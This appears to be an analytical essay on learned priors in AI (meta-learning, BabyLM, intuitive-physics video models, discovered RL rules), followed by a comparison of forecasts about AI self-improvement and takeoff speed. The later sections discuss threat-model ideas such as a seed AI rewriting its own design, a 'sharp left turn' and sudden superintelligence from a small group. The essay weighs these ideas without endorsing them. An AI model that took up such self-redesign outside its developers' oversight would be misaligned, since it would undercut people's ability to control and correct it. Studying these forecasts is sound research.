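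The Bayesian learner was an existing model that learns artificial languages. Each language is a set of strings that follow a rule. For example, the rule "one or more copies of AB" allows AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on, much as English allows repeated prepositional phrases in "the vase on the table in the library". The learner gives more weight to languages whose rules combine fewer basic operations. Solomonoff's universal prior also favors simplicity, but over a far larger set of hypotheses.

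McCoy and Griffiths drew languages at random from this prior. For each language, they made a copy of a neural network, trained the copy on some of the strings and tested it on others. They then adjusted the original network's starting weights so that the next copy would do better after the same training, and repeated the process thousands of times.

They tested the resulting network on 56 languages that they had kept out of the meta-learning. It learned them from nearly as few examples as the Bayesian learner, while the same network with ordinary starting weights needed about ten times as many. The meta-trained network was also much faster, taking at most two and a half minutes to learn a language, while the Bayesian learner took between a minute and a week.

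The gains on real language were much smaller. McCoy and Griffiths trained both networks on 8.5 million words that English-speaking parents said to their children. They measured *perplexity*, where a score of 20 means the model is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. The network with the transferred prior scored 19.67 and the ordinary one 19.75. The prior helped more when data were scarce. In small networks trained on a thirty-second of the text, the scores were 51.2 with the prior and 57.4 without it. The prior also helped with deeply nested phrases, which makes sense because repetition was one of the basic operations in the Bayesian prior.

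### What the network had acquired

*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Tarshish et al., 2026) argues that McCoy and Griffiths's network did not acquire a prior. A Bayesian learner weighs its prior against the data throughout learning, but McCoy and Griffiths changed only the network's initial weights, and nothing keeps the network near them as it learns. The objection is partly about terminology, since good initial weights are an inductive bias even if they are not a prior in the strict Bayesian sense.

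McCoy and Griffiths trained the network for only 6 to 15 passes through the examples of each language. When Well and colleagues trained it for longer, it got better on the examples and worse on new strings, so the helpful bias wore off. They also criticise the original test for covering only the 25 most frequent strings of each language, many of which were in the training examples.

Well and colleagues used a stricter test with a language in which each string is a number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After training on 1,000 strings with at most 16 As each, the network correctly predicted where a string would end for up to 38 As. For longer strings, it always predicted the end too early. A hundred times more training data raised this limit only to 45. The Bayesian learner had found the actual rule, which works for any length.

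The network could therefore count well beyond its examples, but only up to a limit that extra data hardly changed. This fits the finding in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* (Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz, 2025) that meta-learning gives a network useful mechanisms, such as counters, instead of a general preference for simple rules. Meta-learning on a single artificial language could help as much as meta-learning on 5,000, provided that the language encouraged the network to develop a useful mechanism. If this is right, what looks like one broad prior may be a small set of reusable parts. That is similar to the core-knowledge view, except that the parts here are learned and apply to more than one subject.

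### Training on artificial worlds

A model might be able to learn a prior for language from data other than language. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) trained models on artificial grid worlds before showing them any text. Each world is a 12 by 12 grid of cells, each in one of ten states. At every step, a tiny neural network with random weights sets each cell's next state based on the current states of the cell and its eight neighbours. The weights differ between worlds, so each world follows its own hidden rule.

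The team ran the record of each world through an ordinary file-compression program and discarded the worlds whose records shrank too much, because those worlds were too simple. They then cut every grid into two-by-two blocks, treated each block as a token, and trained a model to predict the next token. The grids contain no facts or grammar, so the model can predict them well only by working out each world's rule from the tokens it has already seen, which is a form of in-context learning.

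After training the models on 164 million tokens from grid worlds, the team trained them on ordinary text, mathematics or code. The models reached a given level of performance 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast as models that started from random weights, and finished with 4 to 6 per cent lower perplexity. Training first on grid worlds even worked better than training first on 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text. Most of the benefit came through the attention layers, the parts of a transformer that relate one token to others. Lee and colleagues suggest that these layers carry general skills such as tracking connections over long distances.

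This would be striking evidence for a compact, domain-general prior, but Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) cast doubt on it in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*. They first reproduced one of the experiments and found a similar gain, 5.4 per cent lower perplexity. When they then made the random starting values of the model's word representations about fifty times smaller, the model without grid training improved by 9 per cent and the advantage of grid training disappeared. They did not tune the amount of grid training for the new settings, so doing that might recover some of the gain.

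Stern and colleagues also compared ways to divide a fixed amount of computing power between text and artificial data. Moving some of it from text to artificial data never improved the prediction of text. Even when the model had only 100 million tokens of text, going through them again worked better than training on grids, strings of nested brackets or another artificial language that the team had designed. The models began to lose what they had learned from the artificial data as soon as training on text began. When the team mixed the artificial data in throughout training, the models kept their skill with it but did not become significantly better at predicting text.

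With good starting values, the grid training still helped in one case, when it was added to the full text training and the model had only 50 or 100 million tokens of text. At a billion tokens the benefit was gone. Convolution and the transferred Bayesian prior followed much the same pattern, in that they helped most when data were scarce and a learner with more data could do without them.

The experiment also shows how easily one can mistake a poor starting point for the lack of a sophisticated prior. Changing one number in the initial settings helped more than 164 million tokens of carefully chosen training data. Such a change takes no extra compute, but developers can discover the number's importance only by training models with different values.

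### Whether children hear enough to learn grammar

The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, lets researchers test the argument from the poverty of the stimulus on machines. Contestants train language models on at most 10 million or 100 million words. Bazin and colleagues cite evidence that by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words, children process grammar much as adults do.

The usual test, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences in which only one is grammatical. A pair might be "Who will the judge and the spy visit?" and "Who will the judge visit the spy and?" The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. PoSH-Bench is harder and concentrates on constructions that nativists cite because children rarely hear them. The table shows some of the results that Bazin and colleagues collected.

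| Learner | Words in the training text | Test | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT | 10 million | BLiMP | 81% |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million | BLiMP | 86% |
| GPT-2 | 100 million | BLiMP | 75% |
| People | – | BLiMP | about 90% |
| GPT-2 | 10 million | PoSH-Bench | 65% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent on either test. The models did worst at forming questions. To turn "The dog that can swim can bark" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "can", which belongs to the main clause, rather than the first. Models trained on up to 50 million words hardly did better than chance on such constructions, and more text did not help. In a separate experiment, models trained on speech to children also failed to prefer the rule based on sentence structure over the one based on word order.

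The contest also gives models an advantage over children, because a model may go through its text up to ten times, while a child hears most sentences once. The organisers argue that people can learn again from what they remember hearing, but Bazin and colleagues object that the organisers give no evidence that children learn grammar this way.

These results do not refute the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, but, as Bazin and colleagues say, they do not prove it either. The argument requires that no general learner could acquire grammar from what children hear, and the failure of a few transformers falls well short of showing that. The models also lack other things that children have, such as sight, touch and people who respond to what they say.

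The contest results show how much the choice of learner matters. GPT-BERT, which learns both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones, scored higher after 10 million words than GPT-2 did after 100 million. The two trained on different texts, so the method may not explain the whole difference. Charpentier and colleagues also report that the best entries in 2025 changed the architecture or the training objective. Arranging the text from easy to hard, as in a school curriculum, was the most popular approach but did less well.

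*Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) gives a reason for such differences. When a model is trained on only as much language as a child hears, its behaviour depends mainly on its inductive bias, which comes from its architecture, training procedure and starting values. A BabyLM score therefore largely measures how well one particular bias suits English. If a general learner with a better bias reached human scores, the nativist argument would be much weaker.

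Wilcox et al. (2025), who organise the contest, are more optimistic than Bazin and colleagues. They think the first round showed that models can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-sized dataset, though not yet by methods that resemble human learning. The BLiMP scores support the claim about generalisation for common constructions, but the results on questions do not support it for the constructions that nativists care about most.

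Training models on the kind of language children hear seems to help surprisingly little. GPT-2 got the same BLiMP score from 4.3 million words of Wikipedia as from the same amount of conversation with children. Bazin and colleagues take this as a sign that the models learn differently from infants. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced the fourth round of the contest, which adds Dutch and Chinese. This is useful because a learning bias that suits only English could not explain how children learn whatever language they hear.

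### Learning physics from video

Machines have done better at acquiring expectations about objects, which core-knowledge theorists consider innate in infants. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) tested V-JEPA, a model that learns to predict abstract descriptions of missing parts of videos rather than their exact pixels. It also learns how to form these descriptions. Its designers did not build in the assumption that the world contains objects.

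The researchers borrowed their method from studies of infants. They showed V-JEPA pairs of videos, one of which broke the laws of physics, and checked whether the model's predictions were less accurate for the impossible one. By this measure, V-JEPA identified the impossible video 98 per cent of the time on a test called IntPhys, without training for the task. On another test, InfLevel, it scored only 62 per cent, where guessing would give 50.

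A version of V-JEPA trained on one week of video did significantly better than chance. Byrnes estimates that a three-month-old has been awake for more than six weeks in total. Infants could therefore learn some of what they know about objects by watching, in about the time they have. The result doesn't show that they do learn it this way, and "better than chance" is a low standard. The large gap between V-JEPA's results on the two tests suggests that it has learned some regularities of moving objects and missed others.

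### Search for a learning rule

People designed the learning procedures of all the systems described so far. In reinforcement learning, the procedure includes a rule for how an agent changes its behaviour after it sees the results of its actions. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes DiscoRL, a method in which a computer finds this rule instead.

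DiscoRL also uses meta-learning, but it searches for the learning rule itself, whereas McCoy and Griffiths kept an ordinary learning rule and searched for good starting weights. In the inner loop, a population of agents plays many games, and each agent uses the current rule to update its behaviour and predictions. The outer loop adjusts the rule so that agents which follow it collect more reward. The process repeats with the new rule.

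According to the abstract in Briefly's *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, the discovered rule surpassed all existing ones on Atari games, a standard test. *Paper Notes: Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a blog summary, reports a score of 13.86, averaged over the middle half of the games, on a scale where a human player scores 1. The search had used Atari games, so this score alone doesn't rule out that the rule was specialised for them.

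The rule also worked on ProcGen, which generates new levels at random, on Crafter, a survival game, and on NetHack, a long and intricate dungeon game. None of these was used in the search, so the results are better evidence that the rule is general. A second search over a more varied collection of games produced a stronger rule. The blog concludes that the search for learning rules improves with more computing power and more varied environments, as pretraining does with more data.

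The method has improved considerably since 2020, when Oh, Hessel and colleagues, in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, used only toy environments to search for a rule. That rule transferred to Atari games, but they claimed only "non-trivial performance" there. Five years later, the new rule beat the ones experts had written.

DiscoRL still depends on people to choose the games, the form that a rule can take, and reward as the measure of success. The search therefore starts with some prior, as Marcus would expect, but that prior contains little that is specific to any one game. A high score also doesn't imply sample efficiency, because an agent can reach it after very long training. EfficientZero V2 is better evidence on sample efficiency.

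A search takes a lot of computation because the outer loop has to run the inner loop many times, training agents with each version of the rule. The resulting rule is easy to reuse. Oh and colleagues have published the parameters of their stronger rule, so anyone can train new agents with it without repeating the search. The rule resembles a genome, which an animal can copy in hours even though evolution took a very long time to find it. A pretrained model is also easy to copy, but a developer who wants to use a different architecture usually has to train a new model from scratch, while a learning rule can carry over to the new architecture.

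Researchers also use search for more routine tasks, such as choosing training settings. Stern and colleagues chose many of theirs with a language model that read the results of earlier trials and proposed the next one. They found that it needed fewer trials than a standard statistical method. The language model doing the search has its own learned prior about which settings tend to work.

### Pretraining as evolution, or learning from experience

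Two researchers disagreed about which of these routes to rely on when they spoke on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, a few weeks apart, in 2025. Sutton argued that language models learn to imitate what people say but do not learn from the consequences of their own actions. He wants systems that pursue goals and keep learning from experience, as animals do.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, replied that animals are a misleading model for AI because evolution has built so much into them. His example is a newborn zebra, which runs within minutes. Engineers can't rerun evolution, and he regards pretraining on internet text as a crude but practical substitute. He thinks pretraining gives a model both knowledge and ways of learning, and that having so much knowledge may hold the model back.

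Karpathy's comparison of pretraining to evolution is helpful, but a substitute for evolution does not remove the need for priors. Marcus had already criticised people who describe evolution as just another kind of learning, because evolution is a way of building in prior knowledge, not an alternative to having it. Pretraining also builds in different things from evolution. A genome has little room for facts and cannot keep up with recent ones, while a pretrained model starts with much of what people have written down.

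DiscoRL partly supports Sutton, because a rule that came from agents' experience did better than rules that people wrote. But that experience came from a population of agents over many games. An agent that uses the finished rule benefits from all of it from the start, much as the zebra benefits from its ancestors' lives. Learning from experience therefore still needs an outer loop, but one that learns from simulated worlds instead of human text.

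The choice matters most where rewards are rare, as in Private Eye, a game on which EfficientZero V2 did badly. Pretraining can easily teach a system what to look for, but only on subjects that people have already written about or recorded.

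## What each account predicts about the speed of self-improvement

Researchers' accounts of general intelligence are a poor guide to how fast they expect AI to improve itself, even though the accounts differ on what has to be improved to make an AI system more capable. Byrnes and Cannell both think that the human cortex runs a fairly simple, general learning algorithm, but Byrnes expects a sudden takeoff, while Cannell thinks progress depends on hardware and training. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the economist Robin Hanson both pictured the mind as complicated machinery, but they argued for opposite conclusions about speed. Both disagreements come from assumptions that have little to do with where human intelligence came from.

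### A short algorithm that nobody has found

Byrnes made the case for a sudden takeoff in a 2025 essay. His argument has four premises:

- People can learn almost any subject with one brain design. Without any change to it, they invented farming, science and rockets.
- The learning algorithm behind this must be fairly simple, because the instructions for building a brain fit into a small genome that also has to describe the rest of the body.
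- Large language models do not have this algorithm. They get most of their power from imitating human text, so it is unclear how they could go far beyond what people already know.
- Once researchers have a version of the algorithm that does anything impressive, they will need little more research or computing power to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at nearly all intellectual work.

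He concludes that superintelligence will probably come from a small group, with almost no warning, in a world much like today's.

He guesses that a system as fast and capable as a person could run on something like one gaming graphics card, and that training it would take less than a thousandth of the computation that companies used for language models in 2022. He expects 0 to 30 person-years of research between the first impressive results and superintelligence, whereas AI 2027 forecasts millions. He expects the new approach to go from looking irrelevant to producing superintelligence in two years at most, and he does not rule out that this could happen within a single training run. He is much less sure when somebody will find the algorithm, and says "probably 5 to 25 years".

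Byrnes compares the new systems to AlphaZero. It took a lot of work to get such a self-taught program to the level of a skilled player, but little more to get it far above any human. Developers would also have obvious ways to improve a machine version of the brain's algorithm, such as adding neurons, running it faster, copying it, and merging what the copies had learned.

This takeoff doesn't depend on self-improvement, which would only shorten an already short period. Byrnes thinks that by the time an AI is very good at AI research, it will be very good at everything else too, because the same general ability produces both.

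The inference from a simple algorithm to rapid final progress is doubtful. Byrnes accepts that simple ideas can take a long time to find, and gives the example of causal inference, which confused researchers for decades before Judea Pearl and others supplied an elegant framework. But a long search for the central idea could still be followed by a long period of partial success. Researchers might compensate for a half-understood algorithm with speed, scale and copying, which would spread progress over many years.

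Byrnes replies to this objection that something would have to hold progress back. A system would have to lack an ingredient that it needs to become superintelligent but not to do impressive things, and that takes a long time to supply. He can't think of one. In a footnote he grants that 10,000 small ingredients would have the same effect, but he dismisses the possibility because he believes in a simple core. His prediction therefore depends on the algorithm having few parts. The size of the genome doesn't guarantee this, because six billion bits is enough for 10,000 ingredients of 600,000 bits each.

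Several readers disputed the essay's premise of simplicity in the comments. One said it was incoherent to cite the brain as evidence for something simpler than a language model, since brains are much messier. Another pointed out that several different network designs now match the transformer and none clearly beats it, which suggests that most gains come from scale. A third answered that the designs might share a limit because they share an overall approach, which is close to Byrnes's view.

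A more damaging comment comes from someone who accepts much of his neuroscience. The cortex may build a large predictive model of the world, roughly as a transformer does, and the big differences between people and language models may come from the rest of the brain. If the commenter is right, human-level AI will be a language model with some additions, which companies will probably make one at a time and in public.

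Hardware is another weak point in Byrnes's account. A commenter noted that storing one byte for each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections takes 100 terabytes. A gaming card holds a few tens of gigabytes, so it is thousands of times too small unless nearly all of that storage is unnecessary. If a gaming card is not enough, the new algorithm would need a data centre. Takeoff could still be sudden, but a small group could hardly carry it out unnoticed.

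Other readers questioned how much of what people achieve comes from their brains alone. One asked whether an estimate of what it takes to train a human founder should include the libraries, firms and laws that earlier generations built. Another said that farming grew out of techniques that foragers already used, such as burning land to encourage useful plants. People may have reached farming in many small steps, each relying on what others had worked out before.

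Byrnes's view of language models also has consequences for speed. Suppose a company wants an AI to run a restaurant. He says people who expect language models to keep improving imagine a research project to collect files from successful restaurant owners or build a simulated restaurant for practice, whereas a person would just open a restaurant and learn. A commenter replied that the difference matters little if AI systems can build the practice environment themselves. Byrnes answered that gathering such data is often slow or expensive, and sometimes impossible because nobody has recorded it.

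The evidence since then is mixed. In a February 2026 interview, Byrnes said that he should not have predicted that language models would "plateau", and that their power would have surprised him. He still expects them to struggle in areas no one has written about. Astra's results on unfamiliar games count somewhat against that expectation, though those games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike a restaurant.

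### Evolved complexity as an argument for both sides

The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the mathematician I. J. Good. Yudkowsky turned it into an argument that starts from the brain's evolved structure. Natural selection can only improve an animal through small steps that each help on their own. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky points out that no animal evolved wheels or steel bones, though engineers use wheels and steel. He also thinks evolution gave people a great deal of machinery for vision but none for programming, so we program badly compared with how well we see.

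An AI that could read and rewrite its own design would not have these limits. It could give itself a system specialised for code, as the visual cortex is for vision, use that system to find further improvements, and repeat the process. Yudkowsky called such an AI a "seed AI". On this argument, the more complicated and badly organised the human mind is, the more a deliberate designer can gain by replacing it.

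The conclusion requires another premise, that each improvement helps enough in finding the next one. Yudkowsky himself names the returns on "cognitive reinvestment" as the key issue in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. If each gain makes an AI 10 per cent better at research but the next gain is 20 per cent harder to find, each step takes longer than the last. If the next gain is only 5 per cent harder to find, the steps speed up. Evolved complexity in people has no bearing on which of these is true of AI research.

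Yudkowsky's evidence about returns comes from human evolution. Human ancestors' brains grew over the last few million years despite the disadvantages of large brains, so extra brain tissue must have become increasingly useful to them. He infers that returns to brain size increased as the brain's "software" improved. This is reasonable evidence that intelligence did not reach a limit at the level of apes. But it concerns the benefit of larger brains to animals that competed with one another, and research into learning algorithms may have quite different returns.

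Modern AI also doesn't fit the idea of a seed AI well. An AI could hardly improve its skills by directly editing its billions of parameters. It could rewrite the much shorter code that trains its network, but then someone has to run the training to see the result. If each run cost $2 million and the search took 3,000 runs, the search would cost $6 billion. The "cortex for code" has not appeared either. Today's AI systems learned to program from human code and write code in much the same style as people.

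By 2017, Yudkowsky himself gave self-improvement a smaller role. He preferred the more general question of how fast ability grows with resources and further design work, and observed that Go programs had improved very quickly without redesigning themselves. An AI can also become more capable by writing tools for itself, without changing its own parameters.

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the speed of self-improvement in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) ("foom" is slang for a sudden takeoff). Hanson expected a capable mind to need many separate parts, with no single insight that would improve them all. Different groups would develop different parts and trade or copy them. An advance in one part would do little for the rest, so general ability would rise at roughly the average pace of many small advances, and no project would get far ahead of the others.

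Hanson's argument is sound if the parts are independent and effort grows slowly. But AI researchers could make fast progress even on a mind with many parts by working on them in parallel. A single researcher would need about 19 years to improve a mind with 1,000 parts that each need a week's work. 1,000 copies of an AI researcher could do it in a week if they could all work and test at once. Most of that time saving disappears if the parts interact or the copies have to share computers for their experiments.

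Complex structure means more work to be done, but it may also increase what a good designer can gain, so by itself it supports neither a fast nor a slow takeoff. Yudkowsky's fast takeoff follows if improvements in design help produce further improvements, while Hanson's slower one follows if each improvement helps only the part of the system it changes.

### Why Chollet thinks intelligence cannot explode

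François Chollet argued in 2017 for a stronger conclusion than Hanson's. Intelligence, he wrote, is always specialised for particular problems, and the no-free-lunch theorem shows that no general intelligence exists. A mind's abilities also depend on its body, upbringing, culture and tools, so in his view improving the brain alone does little good because other parts of the system become bottlenecks. Civilisation already improves itself, since better tools help people to make better tools, yet Chollet holds that its problem-solving ability has grown only linearly. He concludes that AI will contribute to this growth but that the growth will stay linear.

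Yudkowsky answered him point by point in the reply published by MIRI. On the theorem, he uses a coin whose bias is unknown. *Laplace's rule of succession* estimates the chance of heads, after M heads and N tails, as

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

After four heads and no tails, for example, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 5/6. The rule works for every bias. A specialist that always gives heads a probability of 0.73 does best if that is the coin's true bias, but it can never learn any other.

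This generality adds little to the log loss, which was used earlier to measure the value of a prior. Suppose the true bias is 0.73 and 146 of 200 flips come up heads. Over the whole series, Laplace's rule loses about 3.7 bits more than the specialist. A person is more general still, because they also notice patterns that Laplace's rule misses, such as heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, tails. Yudkowsky concludes that some learners are much more general than others in the world we live in, even though none is general across all possible worlds. He is right, and Chollet's appeal to the theorem fails for the same reason as other attempts to use it against general learners.

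Chollet's claim about situation and upbringing is harder to dismiss. He says children who grow up without human company never develop normal human intelligence. Yudkowsky replies that this situation was too rare for the brain to have evolved to handle it. The visual cortex also fails to develop normally without light, but this doesn't mean the environment contains all the information needed for vision. He grants that any general learner needs some experience, but it could need three days of it instead of three decades.

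His example of three days is AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself Go in that time and far surpassed players who had learned from centuries of human knowledge. He sees no reason why a future system could not do the same for scientific reasoning, since humanity also taught itself without outside help. But a computer can play a game of Go in seconds and determine the winner from the rules, whereas scientific ideas have to be tested in the world, which often takes months. The example shows that a system can quickly learn what took humans centuries, but not that learning would be quick without a simulator.

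Yudkowsky often tests Chollet's arguments by asking why they would not also have ruled out humans. Chimpanzees depend on their surroundings too, and the cleverest chimpanzee is not much more capable than the rest, yet humans walked on the Moon. For the same reason, he thinks the limited achievements of the most brilliant people are weak evidence of what machines could do. All people share one design, because sexual reproduction breaks up complicated new combinations of genes. If a new ability needed ten genes and half the population carried each one, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten.

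This reply refutes the claim that intelligence can never greatly exceed the present human level. It is a weaker argument about speed, because the gap between chimpanzees and humans took millions of years to develop, and much of it may be due to culture.

The two also disagree about bottlenecks. Chollet says that brains were never a significant limit on AI research. Yudkowsky imagines researchers who think a thousand times faster but still use ordinary computers, and guesses that progress might speed up 50-fold. Chollet's position implies almost no speed-up. Yudkowsky also points to the exponential growth of the world economy, which refutes the general claim that real systems cannot improve exponentially, but not Chollet's claim that science progresses linearly. Yudkowsky broadly agrees that recent scientific progress has been linear, but he blames human institutions, while Chollet blames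 the growing difficulty of training researchers and coordinating their work.

Chollet later began trying to build an AI that improves through experience. According to The Decoder, his laboratory, NDEA, plans a system that discovers new abstractions while solving problems, adds them to a library, and uses them on later problems. This is compatible with his essay, which denied only that such a process would cause an intelligence explosion. But if the library greatly reduced the work needed for each new subject, that would be evidence that a machine can become more general without a new body or upbringing.

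### A universal learner, filled by experience

Unlike Byrnes, Cannell thinks that deep learning already works much as the cortex does. If he is right, there is no secret for a small group to discover. On his account, a learner acquires different abilities from different data, and how good it becomes depends on its size and training. His 2015 essay therefore predicted that human-level AI would arrive around the time developers could train networks with computing power comparable to a brain's.

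He estimated that a single graphics card of the time could train a network with about 10 billion connections. Training one with 100 trillion, his figure for the brain, would therefore take 10,000 cards, which he thought a large organisation might soon afford. He wrote that such AI "may appear suddenly". On his account, a rapid arrival would come from crossing a hardware threshold, and further progress would still require more hardware and training.

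In a later discussion, Cannell traced the different forecasts to whether the brain's algorithms are simple or complex, and whether the brain runs them efficiently. He thought Yudkowsky saw them as complex and inefficiently run, which leaves a clever designer much to gain. He thought Hanson saw them as complex but efficiently run, which favours computer copies of scanned human brains over new designs. Cannell himself saw them as simple and efficiently run. Byrnes's position fits the remaining combination, simple but inefficiently run, since he expects a gaming card to do the work of a brain. His disagreement with Cannell about efficiency matters more for the speed of self-improvement than any of their disagreements about neuroscience.

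Cannell bases his case for the brain's efficiency on the energy it uses to send signals. He estimated that the brain uses about 5 femtojoules (millionths of a billionth of a joule) to move one bit by one millimetre, while computer chips in 2010 used about 240. He put the practical minimum at around 1. If he is right, no redesign will make a brain-like machine thousands of times more energy-efficient than the brain.

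A fast takeoff is still possible even if the brain is efficient. Cannell's opponent in the discussion asked what would happen if an AI filled a refrigerator and used as much electricity as a city block. Cannell replied that computers work best when they run many copies of an AI at once, so extra power would more readily produce many minds than one vastly better mind. But many extra minds could still do a great deal of AI research. Cannell's limit on efficiency also concerns the energy needed to send signals, and a better learning algorithm might need fewer signals.

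Events since 2015 support part of Cannell's forecast. General learning methods, large networks and lots of data have produced AI with a very wide range of skills, and the gains have come over years as companies bought more hardware. But language models still train on far more text than a person reads or hears in a lifetime, which is some evidence against the claim that deep learning and the cortex work alike. If the difference exists because deep learning is missing an idea, Byrnes's forecast becomes more plausible and Cannell's less so.

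### What human history shows

Many arguments for a sudden takeoff appeal to human history. Evolution shaped brains for hundreds of millions of years, and then people went from stone tools to spacecraft in a few thousand. Training might likewise build a learner inside an AI, and that learner's abilities might suddenly start improving faster than training had improved them. AI safety researchers call this a "sharp left turn".

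Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the rapid rise in human capabilities had a cause that AI training lacks. An animal learns throughout its life but reliably passes on only its genes, so nearly all of that learning dies with it. Culture let people keep some of what each generation learned. They had already been learning quickly and losing the results, so their capabilities could rise without a sudden improvement in their brains.

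He estimates the size of the effect. Suppose a brain makes two learning updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years. Then

2 × 20 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.26 billion updates per generation,

while evolution makes one. If culture preserves only one ten-thousandth of this, it still accumulates information more than 100,000 times as fast as genes do. The calculation assumes that one update in a brain is worth as much as one generation of selection. Nobody knows the true exchange rate, but the gap is so large that culture would remain far faster even if Pope had overestimated it a thousandfold.

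AI developers put most of their computing power into training one large model, and they keep the result. To repeat the pattern of human evolution, a developer would have to give the inner learner about a billion times more computation than the outer process, then delete the inner learner after each round. Pope thinks no competent developer would do this. He compares learning about AI from evolution to learning about car safety from a manufacturer that used landmines as hubcaps.

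Some work is still wasted, because a language model usually loses what it works out during a session, and a company may run millions of sessions. A reader debating Byrnes suggested that a million copies of one model could each gather a week's experience and pass it on, as a culture does, by having the next model train on it. Byrnes doubts that this would work for long, because a model that trains on its own conclusions would also learn its mistakes, become more confident in them, and make further mistakes. The reader answered that the copies could check their conclusions by experiment or with people before passing them on.

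Even if this worked well, it could not save as much learning from being thrown away as culture did. A billion times the cost of training a leading model would far exceed the output of the world economy, so nobody can be throwing away that much learning now.

Pope's argument removes one reason to expect a sudden takeoff, but he says a fast one could still happen for other reasons. AI systems might do AI research, and progress could accelerate sharply once they contribute more than people do. They might also seek out training data, such as by running rapid cycles of biological experiments. He expects both to be less abrupt than the rise of culture, because in neither case would AI development suddenly start using a learning process many orders of magnitude faster than any used before.

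He also argues that people came to master so many subjects because each generation added to the knowledge that the next one learned from, not because evolution made some small change to the brain. He concludes that an AI should not become more general all at once without a matching extension of its training data. But culture presumably needed a brain able to use it. Other apes also learn from one another but have not built up anything comparable, so some change in the brain may have been necessary, even if it was not sufficient. Byrnes stresses that people created all this knowledge without a teacher, and an AI with the same ability might create its own much faster.

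### What it would cost to search for a prior

If no one can design the right prior, a computer will have to search for it. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used biology to estimate how much computation it might take to train an AI with transformative effects. Her estimates predate ChatGPT, but they still illustrate how widely the amount could vary. The table converts them into time on a machine that performs 10^21 operations a second, roughly what a million of Nvidia's H100 chips could do at full speed.

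| Quantity | Operations | Time at 10^21 operations a second |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime of learning | about 10^24 | 17 minutes |
| Training GPT-4, for comparison | about 2 × 10^25 | 5.6 hours |
| Cotra's estimate based on the genome | about 10^33 | 32,000 years |
| Re-running evolution | about 10^41 | 3 trillion years |

The lifetime figure is 10^15 operations a second, a common estimate for the brain, multiplied by 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years. The evolution figure corresponds to all the nervous systems on Earth together performing 10^25 operations a second for 10^16 seconds, or a little over 300 million years. The genome figure is for a system that has about as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes and gets feedback on each attempt only after a long time.

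A lifetime of learning takes so little time because the learner already has its prior. Evolution's total includes the computation used to find that prior, and is 10^17 times the lifetime figure. Byrnes guesses that training would take even less computation than a lifetime, at most about 2 × 10^22 operations, which this machine could perform in 20 seconds.

GPT-4's training used about 20 times the computation of a human lifetime, yet the model did not learn like a person. So a lifetime's worth of computation is not enough without the right algorithm or the right experience, but experiments at that scale are affordable. According to a comment under Byrnes's essay, 3 × 10^23 operations cost about $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 five years later. The commenter thought someone might therefore find a better approach soon, since researchers could never before run many trials at this scale.

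Developers could not feasibly re-run evolution, but they probably would not have to. Evolution selected for many traits besides intelligence, such as immunity and digestion, and most nervous systems belonged to very small animals that were not becoming more intelligent. Each life also provided little information for selection, essentially the number of surviving offspring, while ordinary training adjusts every parameter of a network after each batch of examples. Engineers can also start with learning methods that already work and abandon bad ideas early. DiscoRL, for example, found its learning rule using only video games.

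Shorter tests could make the search much faster. The machine in the table would take about 32 years to search through a million candidates if each had to live a full human lifetime, but less than 12 days if one-thousandth of a lifetime were enough to recognise a good candidate. How well a short test predicts long-term learning is therefore one of the main uncertainties in any forecast based on search.

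The evolution figure could also be too low. It includes the operations needed to simulate nervous systems but not the world they live in. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom raised another problem in 2012. We could only find ourselves on a planet where intelligent life evolved, however rare such planets are. If evolution produced intelligence on one suitable planet in a trillion, the inhabitants of that planet would still see only the one history in which it succeeded. An engineer who copied the process might need a trillion attempts, which would raise the total from 10^41 operations to 10^53.

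Shulman and Bostrom point out that other branches of the evolutionary tree provide some evidence against such extreme luck. Octopuses and crows became good at solving problems independently of our ancestors, and we could have existed without them. Their abilities suggest that intelligence of that level evolves fairly easily, but aren't evidence of how hard the remaining steps to human intelligence were.

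### The predictions compared

Certain events would make each forecast look wrong. Of the times given below for when each forecast could be tested, only Byrnes's is based on his own estimate. The others are inferred from the arguments.

| Account | What must be improved | Time to test one change | Predicted speed | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes: a short, undiscovered algorithm | The learning algorithm itself | A couple of weeks for full training, less for a small trial | At most two years from apparent irrelevance to superintelligence | The new kind of learner does useful work but then needs many years of further research. |
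| Yudkowsky: complex structure that an AI can redesign | The AI's own design and tools | Hours if the AI can check a change directly, otherwise a training run | Fast, if each gain helps enough with the next | AI systems do most AI research, but each further gain takes longer than the last. |
| Hanson: many separate parts | Each part, by separate work | Short for one part, longer for the whole system | Gradual, with no project far ahead | One new method quickly improves ability in many unrelated subjects. |
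| Chollet: intelligence tied to its situation | Minds, tools and culture together | Often years, because changes must prove themselves in use | Roughly linear | An AI's general ability rises at an accelerating rate while its surroundings stay much the same. |
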